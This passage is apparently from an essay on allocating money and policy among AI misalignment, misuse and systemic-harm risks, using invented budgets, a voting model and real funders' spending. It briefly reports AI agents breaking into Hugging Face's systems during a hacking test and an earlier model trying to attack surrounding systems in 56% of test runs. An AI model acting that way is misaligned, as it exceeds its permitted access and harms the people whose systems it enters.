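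A few months can be valuable if defenders use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. The value of a restriction therefore depends partly on how much a government spends on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about misuse. An attacker can wait for a public model to catch up, but a company could lose control of its most advanced system before anyone has copied it, so delaying frontier models might matter more for misalignment.

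They point out that defenders have already adapted to software that finds security flaws much faster than people can. Companies and volunteers used these tools to repair their own systems, although for a painful period teenagers could bring down major websites. The comparison has become weaker since May. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's Astra model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks, whereas most of the older tools only find flaws. But defenders can use Astra too, and OpenAI planned to widen their access first.

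Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They admit that the American government is bad at the work resilience requires. This weakens their comparison, because a legislator deciding on a restriction has to compare it with the resilience spending that will actually happen. They reply that a government which learns to make policy competently will also be ready for the technologies that come after AI.

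### The same decision in a moral parliament

Suppose the parliament votes on the licensing law. The seats are split 15/25/60 as before, and all the delegates want to minimize expected deaths. They accept the other invented numbers but disagree about the probability of misalignment.

| Delegates | Seats | Their probability | Expected deaths the law prevents, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 15 | 10% | 79.6 million |
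| Misuse | 25 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| Systemic harms | 60 | 0.01% | −320,000 |

The law fails by 60 votes to 40. A majority vote depends only on whether the median delegate's probability is above the 0.05% threshold, and here the median is 0.01%. The seat-weighted average probability is about 1.5%, 30 times the threshold, so a parliament that averaged its forecasts would adopt the law. If the misalignment delegates raised their estimate from 10% to 90%, the vote wouldn't change, but if 11 of the systemic-harms delegates raised theirs from 0.01% to 0.06%, the law would pass by 51 to 49.

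Trading votes lets a worried minority win. Say those 11 delegates keep their original estimate but want a law against surveillance that the other 49 in their delegation oppose. The 40 supporters of licensing could vote for the surveillance law in return for 11 votes on licensing, and both laws would pass. The 11 should agree only if the surveillance law matters more to them than avoiding the 320,000 deaths they expect from licensing. That figure would be 400,000 deaths if they thought misalignment was impossible, and 80,000 if they gave it a probability of 0.04%. Both the 11 and the delegates who want their votes need a probability to judge what those votes are worth. Trading also gives the misalignment delegates a reason to hide how worried they are, since the others could demand more in return for their votes, whereas averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate.

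A lottery in proportion to votes would give the law a 40% chance of passing. As with the budget, the delegates can bargain to avoid the lottery. Suppose a milder law, which licenses only the largest models, removes 5% of the risk but causes 100,000 deaths. The systemic-harms delegates expect it to cause a net 60,000 deaths, compared with 128,000 from the lottery (40% of 320,000). The misuse delegates expect it to prevent 300,000 deaths instead of 160,000, and the misalignment delegates about 40 million instead of 32 million. All three groups prefer the milder law to the lottery. This bargain is possible because a licensing law can be made stricter or milder. If the question were whether to publish a model's weights, there might be no milder option, and the delegates would have to accept the lottery or let the majority decide.

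Some delegates might refuse to treat the law as a calculation, because they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. A delegate who treats this as an absolute rule needs no probability, but also can't take part in trades, because no offer would change their position. The rule is less absolute in the May essay, which accepts even an extraordinary intervention if the justification is strong enough. A delegate who agrees must decide how strong the evidence of danger has to be, which is hard without some idea of the probability that the evidence supports.

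### OpenAI's pause in 2026

Companies already make decisions like this. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules call "Critical". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company paused as a result.

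The company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls, and the company gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. A pause is easier to divide than a release of weights because a company can choose which runs to stop and for how long, though each run still either goes ahead or doesn't.

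OpenAI gave no probability of catastrophe and no figure for the cost of the pause, though it mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its rule is based on what a model can do. A model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help is Critical and needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI can apply this rule without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but someone had to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough and how much evidence is enough to end the pause.

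One piece of that evidence was a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving a difficult task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra's true rate is zero. If a model made no attempts in 300 independent tests, a rate of up to about 1% would still be plausible. When OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it was judging how much remaining risk was acceptable, though it didn't state the amount.

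Other developers can judge differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said the same month that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The contrast was smaller in practice, since Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that reinforcement learning had mostly resumed but some high-risk training environments were still paused for review.

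A company's pause is also poor evidence of the probability that would justify a law. The company bears the cost of delay but only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it may keep training at a probability that would lead a government to stop it. It may also pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as the legal consequences of another break-in.

### Whether concern about extinction crowds out other harms

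The harm a policy does includes the loss of any useful work it displaces. If passing the licensing law led legislators to drop another law that would have cut systemic harms by 10%, the deaths counted against the licensing law would double to 800,000 and the threshold would rise to 0.1%. Some critics think that talking about extinction also displaces useful work. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues think people tend to focus their limited attention on the same subjects because they take cues from one another. They also fear that rules written for superintelligence will fit other problems badly. Limits on open models, for example, could make it harder to prevent monopolies.

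The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, so critics need to show more than that both concerns exist. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions several of them. For instance, if talk of extinction coincided with a rush of investment in AI, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. More investment also wouldn't necessarily mean less work on present harms. But the paper accepts that the talk could distract people if it concerned only imaginary future systems and explicitly played down current problems.

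Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Two were run in the United States and one was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment collected all three kinds of rating.

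The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in Study 1 or 2 | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
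| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall in perceived impact in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The increases are mostly too uncertain to show that fear of extinction makes people more worried about present harms. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments, but they are better evidence that the worries aren't substitutes than that they are complements.

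The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about budgets. This is because someone filling in a rating scale can give every risk a high score, whereas a funder who gives more to one risk has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also very different from working for years in a ministry where everyone discusses the same risk.

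Attention may even move in the other direction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, but that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

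Some work also reduces several risks at once, as the misalignment and misuse delegates found when they pooled their money. Richards and colleagues worry about distraction, but they want researchers to study how AI systems learn to manipulate people because this would help now as well as later. A lower probability is enough to justify a policy with such side benefits. If the licensing law also cut the risk of misuse by 10%, it would prevent another 160,000 expected deaths, and its threshold would fall from 0.05% to 0.03%.

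### Agreement without shared reasons

Let *B* be a policy's side benefits, measured as the expected deaths it prevents from causes other than misalignment. The policy is worth adopting if *p* is above the threshold (*C* − *B*) / (*r* × *L*). A "no regret" policy is one for which *B* is larger than *C*, so it is worth adopting even when *p* is zero. Suppose a law requiring companies to report AI incidents costs the equivalent of 20,000 deaths and cuts systemic harms by 1%, or 40,000 deaths. All 100 delegates would vote for it without needing to estimate the probability of misalignment.

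The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks cooperate on policy in this way, by choosing projects that both groups support, each for its own reasons. One researcher might want incident reports to find discrimination in hiring, and another to learn when models try to evade their monitors.

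Coalitions of this kind may be necessary, because no single worry dominates among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas out of 24 that concerned them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Anyone who wants a law against one of these dangers will need votes from people who worry more about other dangers.

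But the disagreement about shares can return when somebody has to carry out the policy. For example, a regulator with 20 investigators must decide how many will look into discrimination and how many into models that evade monitoring. Agreement also doesn't guarantee action. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that people on both sides supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government had taken no concrete steps.

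Agreeing on easy measures can also be a bad bargain for those most worried. The misalignment delegates estimate that the licensing law would prevent 79.6 million expected deaths, while the reporting law would prevent 20,000 after its costs if it doesn't affect misalignment. If the legislature has time for only one law, these delegates should give up a great deal to make it the licensing law, and a delegate who thinks misalignment is impossible should resist just as firmly.

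## What happens to the shares when evidence changes

Each budget in the earlier sections used one set of probabilities. A real fund sets its budget again every year, and by then its staff may have seen new forecasts, new experiments or a serious accident. An expected-value maximizer moves money whenever an estimate changes. A fund that chooses its shares some other way needs a separate rule for changing them, or it will keep spending 15% on misalignment whether the news is good or bad.

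### Sempere's objection

Fixed amounts can leave a funder with less of everything it wants, as Nuño Sempere argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). He imagines a funder with two causes, one producing green units of good and the other red. Each cause gets the same amount of money every year and spends it on its best grants. For simplicity, every grant here costs the same.

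In the first year, the weakest green grant the funder supports produces 10 greens, and the best red grant it rejects would have produced 2 reds, so the funder must value a green at more than 0.2 reds. The weakest red grant it supports produces 3 reds, and the best green grant it rejects would have produced 5 greens, so it must value a green at less than 0.6 reds.

The next year brings worse green grants and better red ones, but the funder spends the same amount on each colour. Suppose (these numbers are not Sempere's) that the weakest green grant produces 4 greens when the same money could have bought 4 reds, and the weakest red grant produces 6 reds when the same money could have bought 3 greens. These choices imply that a green is worth between 1 and 2 reds, which contradicts the first year's range. The funder could have done better overall by moving one grant's money in each year.

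| | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|
| First year: move one grant's money from red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Second year: move the same amount from green to red | −4 | +4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

The funder spends the same total and gets more greens and more reds. It doesn't need to know how the two compare to see that this is better, so the objection also applies to funders who think their causes have no common scale.

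Finding such moves is harder because the funder has to estimate the value of grants it rejects. Sempere says these estimates are fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He guesses that better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

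The funder must also know in the first year what the second year will bring. In the comments on Sempere's post, Karthik Tadepalli pointed out that total funding rises and falls too, and that nobody knows how much a smaller total should raise the standard for the last grant. Sempere answered that a funder could use expected values, but admitted this would require forecasting that doesn't exist yet.

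### Buckets that save, borrow and trade

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Sempere that fixing the yearly amounts causes the problem, and that a funder with a single worldview would also have it if it spent the same in good years and bad ones. He would let each bucket save for later years or borrow from them. In the example, the red bucket could hold back the money for one grant in the first year, losing 3 reds, and spend it in the second to gain 4. The green bucket could borrow that sum, gaining 5 greens in the first year and losing 4 when it repays. The totals match the table. If the funder can't change its yearly total, this is the same transaction, because the green bucket can borrow only what the red bucket saves.

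Ngo also likes trades between buckets, but he warned against relying on a worldview's own estimate of how much weight it deserves. If supporters of a worldview focused on AI risk grew more alarmed every year, they might borrow more and more from the factory farming bucket and promise to repay it once they became less alarmed. But factory farming has its own bucket so that the money stays there if the AI worldview is totally wrong. Since that worldview could be that wrong, nobody can assume that its supporters are as likely to become less alarmed as more alarmed.

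In the invented AI fund, suppose the misalignment bucket borrows $10 million from the systemic-harms bucket in the first year, $20 million in the second, and so on up to $50 million in the fifth. By then it owes $150 million, ten times its annual budget of $15 million, and the systemic-harms bucket has only $10 million a year left to spend. A limit on debt would prevent this, but it would work like a cap, and somebody would have to choose the amount.

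A well-calibrated forecaster wouldn't borrow this way for long. If she expects to put the probability of misalignment at 2% next year, she has reason to put it at 2% now, so on average her forecasts should fall about as much as they rise. The lenders can't easily tell whether a borrower is such a forecaster. Ngo suggested that people who hold the AI worldview make concrete predictions about what would make them more or less alarmed. He conceded that this would take a lot of new intellectual work, and the forecasting groups of 2023 found it difficult.

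Sempere disliked the alternative, in which the buckets never trade, even more. As the AI worldview's estimate of the risk rises, the funder gives up more and more reduction in AI risk for each unit of animal welfare. Ngo agreed that this was unappealing but thought every scheme had unappealing results. Sempere also doubted that a foundation with one main donor contains several agents who need protection from one another, and Ngo pointed out that one person can hold several worldviews.

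How the funder defines its buckets also affects how far money can move. Sempere imagined that every animal except one koala had died. An animal bucket would spend its whole budget on the koala, even if the money could do far more for people. Michael St. Jules replied that funders should define buckets by moral outlook rather than by cause. People who care about animals normally care about people too, so the staff of a bucket defined by that outlook would stop spending on the koala. For the AI fund, this favors a bucket for people who put ordinary harms first but also want humanity to survive, because they would move some of their bucket's money to misalignment if it began to look much more likely.

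Tadepalli also objected that if a bucket went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million, few organizations that relied on it could plan or keep their staff. Sempere thought rebalancing every few years would deal with this. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to keep its budgets fairly stable from year to year and to spread major changes, especially cuts, over several years. Gradual change is sensible if evidence arrives slowly, but it could leave a risk underfunded if that risk grows tenfold in one year.

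### A forecast that rises tenfold

Suppose the invented fund's forecast of misalignment rises from 0.1% to 1%, while its shares stay at 15/25/60. The implied probability is still 1 in 8,000, because it isn't calculated from the forecast. The forecast rises from 8 to 80 times the probability that would justify the budget, and the share that maximizes expected value rises from 59% to 93%.

If doubling the money for a risk removes 1% of its expected loss, the fixed split leads to about 99,000 more expected deaths than the best split at the lower forecast, and 1.9 million more at the higher one. The directors may have judged the first figure acceptable for the sake of respecting several worldviews, but they never made that decision about the second.

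Sempere's trade would help if the directors had known in the first year that the forecast would rise to 1%. Suppose they move $5.5 million from the misalignment bucket to the systemic-harms bucket in the first year, and move $5 million back in the second. This prevents about 280,000 expected deaths from misalignment over the two years, and about 40 from systemic harms. But nobody could have planned this in the first year, because anyone who knew the forecast would rise should have raised it immediately. The directors could only have agreed in advance on how to respond if the forecast rose.

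The shares could follow the fund's credence in each worldview. Coefficient Giving divides its money broadly in this way, but says it might not if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated. Suppose the fund's 0.1% forecast comes from 15% credence in a worldview in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.67%, and the chance is zero if that worldview is wrong. New experiments then convince the worldview's supporters that the chance is 6.7%. The fund's forecast rises to 1%, but its credence in the worldview is still 15%, so misalignment's share doesn't change.

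Other evidence might make the worldview itself more believable. An event that is three times as likely if the worldview is right as if it is wrong would raise the fund's credence from 15% to 35%. Misalignment's share would also rise to 35%, even though the forecast would only go from 0.1% to 0.23%. Under this rule, a small change in the forecast can more than double the share while a tenfold change has no effect, because the share depends on the fund's credence in the worldview and not on what its supporters think.

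Under the deal that Open Philanthropy described, a worldview gets more money when a risk passes *X*%, so the shares depend directly on the forecast. Suppose a deal made in advance between the fund's buckets doubles misalignment's share to 30% if the forecast rises above 0.5%, and cuts it to 5% if the forecast falls below 0.02%. The other two risks gain or lose in proportion. When the forecast reaches 1%, the split becomes about 30/21/49 and misalignment's implied probability rises to 1 in 3,300.

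A trigger like this requires the directors to write down a probability, and some of them may have adopted fixed shares to avoid doing that. It also gives the misalignment staff a reason to report 0.51% when they believe 0.49%, because the difference is worth $15 million. The directors could use an event as the trigger instead. For example, they might have agreed to raise the share if an AI agent broke into an outside company's systems without being told to, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have met that condition. They would still have needed to decide beforehand how much more to spend, and that amount should depend on how much the event raises the probability of a catastrophe.

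The third rule is the "outlier opportunities" principle in Open Philanthropy's 2018 update, under which a funder pays for exceptional projects like the rare-disease treatment described earlier. Karnofsky thought the first money spent under a worldview might often qualify too, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants and advise other donors. He called this highly debatable in any specific case.

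Under this principle, the shares change when a particular project stands out. A tenfold higher forecast makes every misalignment grant ten times as valuable, so none stands out. If researchers found a $3 million project that would do as much as hundreds of millions spent in the usual way, the money for it should come from the systemic-harms bucket, and the split would become 18/25/57. Sempere considers the principle inelegant and would rather estimate how much progress on one cause is worth in terms of another.

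The table shows the fund after its forecast has risen to 1%.

| Rule | Misalignment's share | Forecast divided by implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 15% | 80 |
| Shares follow credence, and only the worldview's own estimate has changed | 15% | 80 |
| Outlier principle, with one $3 million project | 18% | 63 |
| Trigger at 0.5% | 30% | 33 |
| Expected value | 93% | 1 |

The trigger moves the most money of the three rules, but only because the directors chose to double the share. They could have raised it further, to as much as the 93% that maximizes expected value, but the skeptics would presumably have asked for something in return.

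### Coefficient Giving's spending since 2024

Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its spending on AI since 2024. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives the figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |

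Both amounts roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so AI's share of the total only fell from 85% to 84%. The 2026 figures aren't comparable, because one is a forecast for the whole year and the other covers only part of it.

The organization's leaders didn't foresee an increase this large. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, said that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would be busy helping to start new organizations. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote there that he had at first doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half expected progress to slow, and it hadn't. According to *Request for proposals biosecurity*, which closed in May, the organization's biosecurity team was expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. The team had passed $150 million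 by about September.

Oehlsen gives two main reasons for moving faster on AI. First, many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected. Her own estimate has also moved earlier because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and her own use of the technology. Second, she expects new donors to enter the field. Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

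Neither reason requires a higher probability of catastrophe. If the danger stays the same but arrives sooner, it makes sense to spend sooner. Berger's explanation for 2025 is about responsiveness. Giving to technical AI safety, a narrower category than the one in the table, rose from $46 million to $157 million, and he wrote that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more tractable. A lack of money and talent now held the work back more than a lack of useful research directions. The second director in the section on implied probabilities, who thought misalignment fairly likely but hard to reduce with money, would behave this way.

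The earlier, smaller budgets may not reflect what the staff believed either. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an account of the same funder's hiring, having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A probability calculated from the $168 million of 2024 might therefore reflect how many people the organization had managed to hire.

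Oehlsen does not include the agent break-ins of 2026 among her reasons. She mentions the Hugging Face attack only when describing Redwood Research, a grantee whose chief scientist helped investigate it. Her staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August, the month after the attack. Although the timing suggests a link and the funder can act quickly (it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation), Oehlsen describes a change that had been under way for a year and a half.

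The AI companies reacted to the incidents more openly, with OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work in November. The transfer covers alignment, security and monitoring together, so it doesn't show how the company weighs misalignment against misuse. Neither does the estimate that 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety.

Coefficient Giving's other buckets have also grown. In 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets, funded jointly with GiveWell. It also set aside $175 million that year for GiveWell's recommendations, more than it had previously committed. Global health has received the largest share of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's giving so far, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, although Tuna worries that competition is pushing AI forward faster than society can adapt.

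Conflict between buckets is easier to manage when the total budget grows. If the invented fund's budget tripled to $300 million and all the new money went to misalignment, the split would be $215 million, $25 million and $60 million. Misalignment's share would rise to 72% and the implied probability to about 1 in 560, without a cut to any bucket. The fund could respond to most of the change in its forecast without telling the systemic-harms staff that their work had become less important. Berger still sees some decisions where one worldview's gain is another's loss, but he wants his staff to pay less attention to them now that nearly every fund has more money.

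### Other funders

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, doesn't divide its announced spending by the three risks. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). About a quarter of that went to an AI safety fund ($1 million) and research on controlling very capable systems ($950,000). It then promised at least $1 billion for 2026, but this also covers medical research and community programs.

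The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" program combines making models safer, protecting young users, and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or created with AI. These correspond roughly to misalignment, systemic harms and misuse. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) also lists work on jobs, the economy and mental health. An outsider can't calculate an implied probability from a budget like this, because a dollar for "resilience" might go toward any of the three risks.

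Individual donors tend to concentrate on one kind of risk. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research into threats to humanity, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has long been interested in what happens to ordinary people if AI transforms the economy. Altman contributed $14 million to a $60 million experiment that gave about 1,000 lower-income people $1,000 a month for three years. The overall split among risks therefore depends partly on which donors are rich, and no parliament or rule sets it.

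Coefficient Giving's nearest equivalent is a call for proposals on health and wellbeing as AI transforms the world, which it expects to fund with $10–30 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) notes that the call emphasizes low- and middle-income countries and doesn't fund developing new AI tools for specific health problems. The call covers both AI's benefits and its risks, so only part of the money would count as spending against systemic harms. Coefficient Giving also makes grants that it doesn't publish, and *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only the public ones.

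Much more money may come from AI companies' shareholders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described a possible $40 billion a year that depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

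When donors give shares in AI companies, safety budgets rise and fall with those companies' success. If the technology advances quickly, the shares are likely to be worth more just when safety work is more urgent. This is a crude way to respond to evidence without a forecast. But if investors lose confidence in AI companies because their systems have proved dangerous, the money would shrink as the need for it grew. The new donors also owe their wealth to the industry whose risks they would be ranking.

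### Effort against concentrated power

Some people who want to protect the long-term future have also changed their minds about which AI risk matters most. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that they now worry more about AI helping a few people seize extreme power. She suggests several reasons. AI systems understand human intentions better than some people expected ten years ago, so misalignment looks less likely. More people now work on alignment, so each additional person may contribute less. AI is advancing quickly, but steadily enough for ambitious people to see what control of it would give them. The American government also seems less willing to regulate AI companies and less respectful of the separation of powers.

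These are changes in probability and responsiveness, so they should affect any allocation based on expected value, but Hutchinson isn't sure how far to follow them. A broader coalition shares the concern about concentrated power, which gives people a reason to emphasize it even if the evidence hasn't changed. She is nervous that she is partly deferring to the general mood.

In a comment on Hutchinson's post, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labor as work on AI-enabled concentration of power, after adjusting for quality. He thinks the recent shift is partly a correction of that ratio. The figure is rough, and he put a question mark after it. It covers only the effective altruism and AI safety communities, so it leaves out, for example, competition lawyers and groups that defend democratic institutions, whose work might also prevent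 a seizure of power.

MacAskill also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February. They ranked concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second among nine causes. The sample is tiny and, as he says, probably unrepresentative. The question asked where they would put one more highly capable person, and the answer depends on how many people already work on each cause. With logarithmic returns, if misalignment gets 50 times as much effort as concentrated power, the next person does more good working on concentrated power unless misalignment's expected loss is more than 50 times as large. A respondent could therefore rank concentrated power first and still think misalignment is the much greater danger.

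People also disagree about the size of the loss. MacAskill thinks the human species would more likely than not survive this century even if AI took control from it, with a probability of perhaps 80% or more, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Billions of people could die even if the species survived. But if the invented fund assumed that nobody died in 80% of misalignment catastrophes and everybody died in the rest, the expected loss from each one would fall from 8 billion deaths to 1.6 billion. At a probability of 1%, misalignment's best share would fall from 93% to 74%. The fund's 15/25/60 split, unchanged, would imply a probability of 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 8,000.

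### What one real portfolio implies

The implied-probability formula suits Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets because both belong to its worldview about global catastrophes, where its staff are supposed to maximize. Berger says the organization has historically tried to equalize what the last dollar achieves within cause areas and sometimes across them.

The calculation for 2025 assumes that all $351 million for AI goes to reducing misalignment and all $65 million for biosecurity goes to preventing a deliberate biological attack. It also assumes that returns are logarithmic, that both risks are equally responsive to spending, and that no other funder works on either. It uses the invented losses of 8 billion deaths for misalignment and 80 million for misuse, and the invented 2% probability of misuse. Spending on misalignment is 351/65, or 5.4, times spending on misuse, and the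 loss from misuse is 0.01 times the loss from misalignment. Multiplying 5.4 by 0.01 by 2% gives an implied probability of misalignment of about 0.11%, or 1 in 930.

| Change | Implied probability of misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11% |
| Use the budgets for 2024 | 0.11% |
| Count only the $157 million for technical AI safety | 0.05% |
| Misalignment is ten times less responsive to money | 1.1% |
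| The biological catastrophe also kills 8 billion people | 11% |
| Others spend $1 billion a year on biosecurity and nothing on misalignment | 0.007% |

The figures in the table range from 0.007% to 11%, so none of them is a reliable estimate of Coefficient Giving's opinion. The assumption about biological losses is probably the least realistic, because the biosecurity team concentrates on worst-case pandemics rather than attacks that kill 80 million people. But 2% may be much too high for a worst-case pandemic, since one that kills everyone is less likely than a smaller one. Without the 2%, the budget implies only that misalignment is about five times as likely as an equally deadly biological catastrophe, and even this ratio depends on the assumptions about responsiveness and other funders.

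A comparison with systemic harms would be weaker still, because Coefficient Giving's call for work on them belongs to a different worldview, and the funder doesn't claim to maximize across worldviews by one standard. If it spends $1 billion on misalignment in 2026 and nothing on systemic harms beyond the call's $10–30 million, the invented losses imply a probability of misalignment between 1.7% and 5%. That range happens to include the median AI expert's 3% forecast in the 2022 tournament.

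The implied probability hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although Coefficient Giving's leaders were becoming more worried about how soon powerful AI would arrive. The same news may have affected both budgets. Its biosecurity team expects viruses that people engineer with AI tools to be among the biggest new biological threats, so faster progress in AI is a reason to spend more on both risks. If both become twice as likely, the best split between them stays the same. An outsider would have to look at the total, which more than doubled, to see the change.
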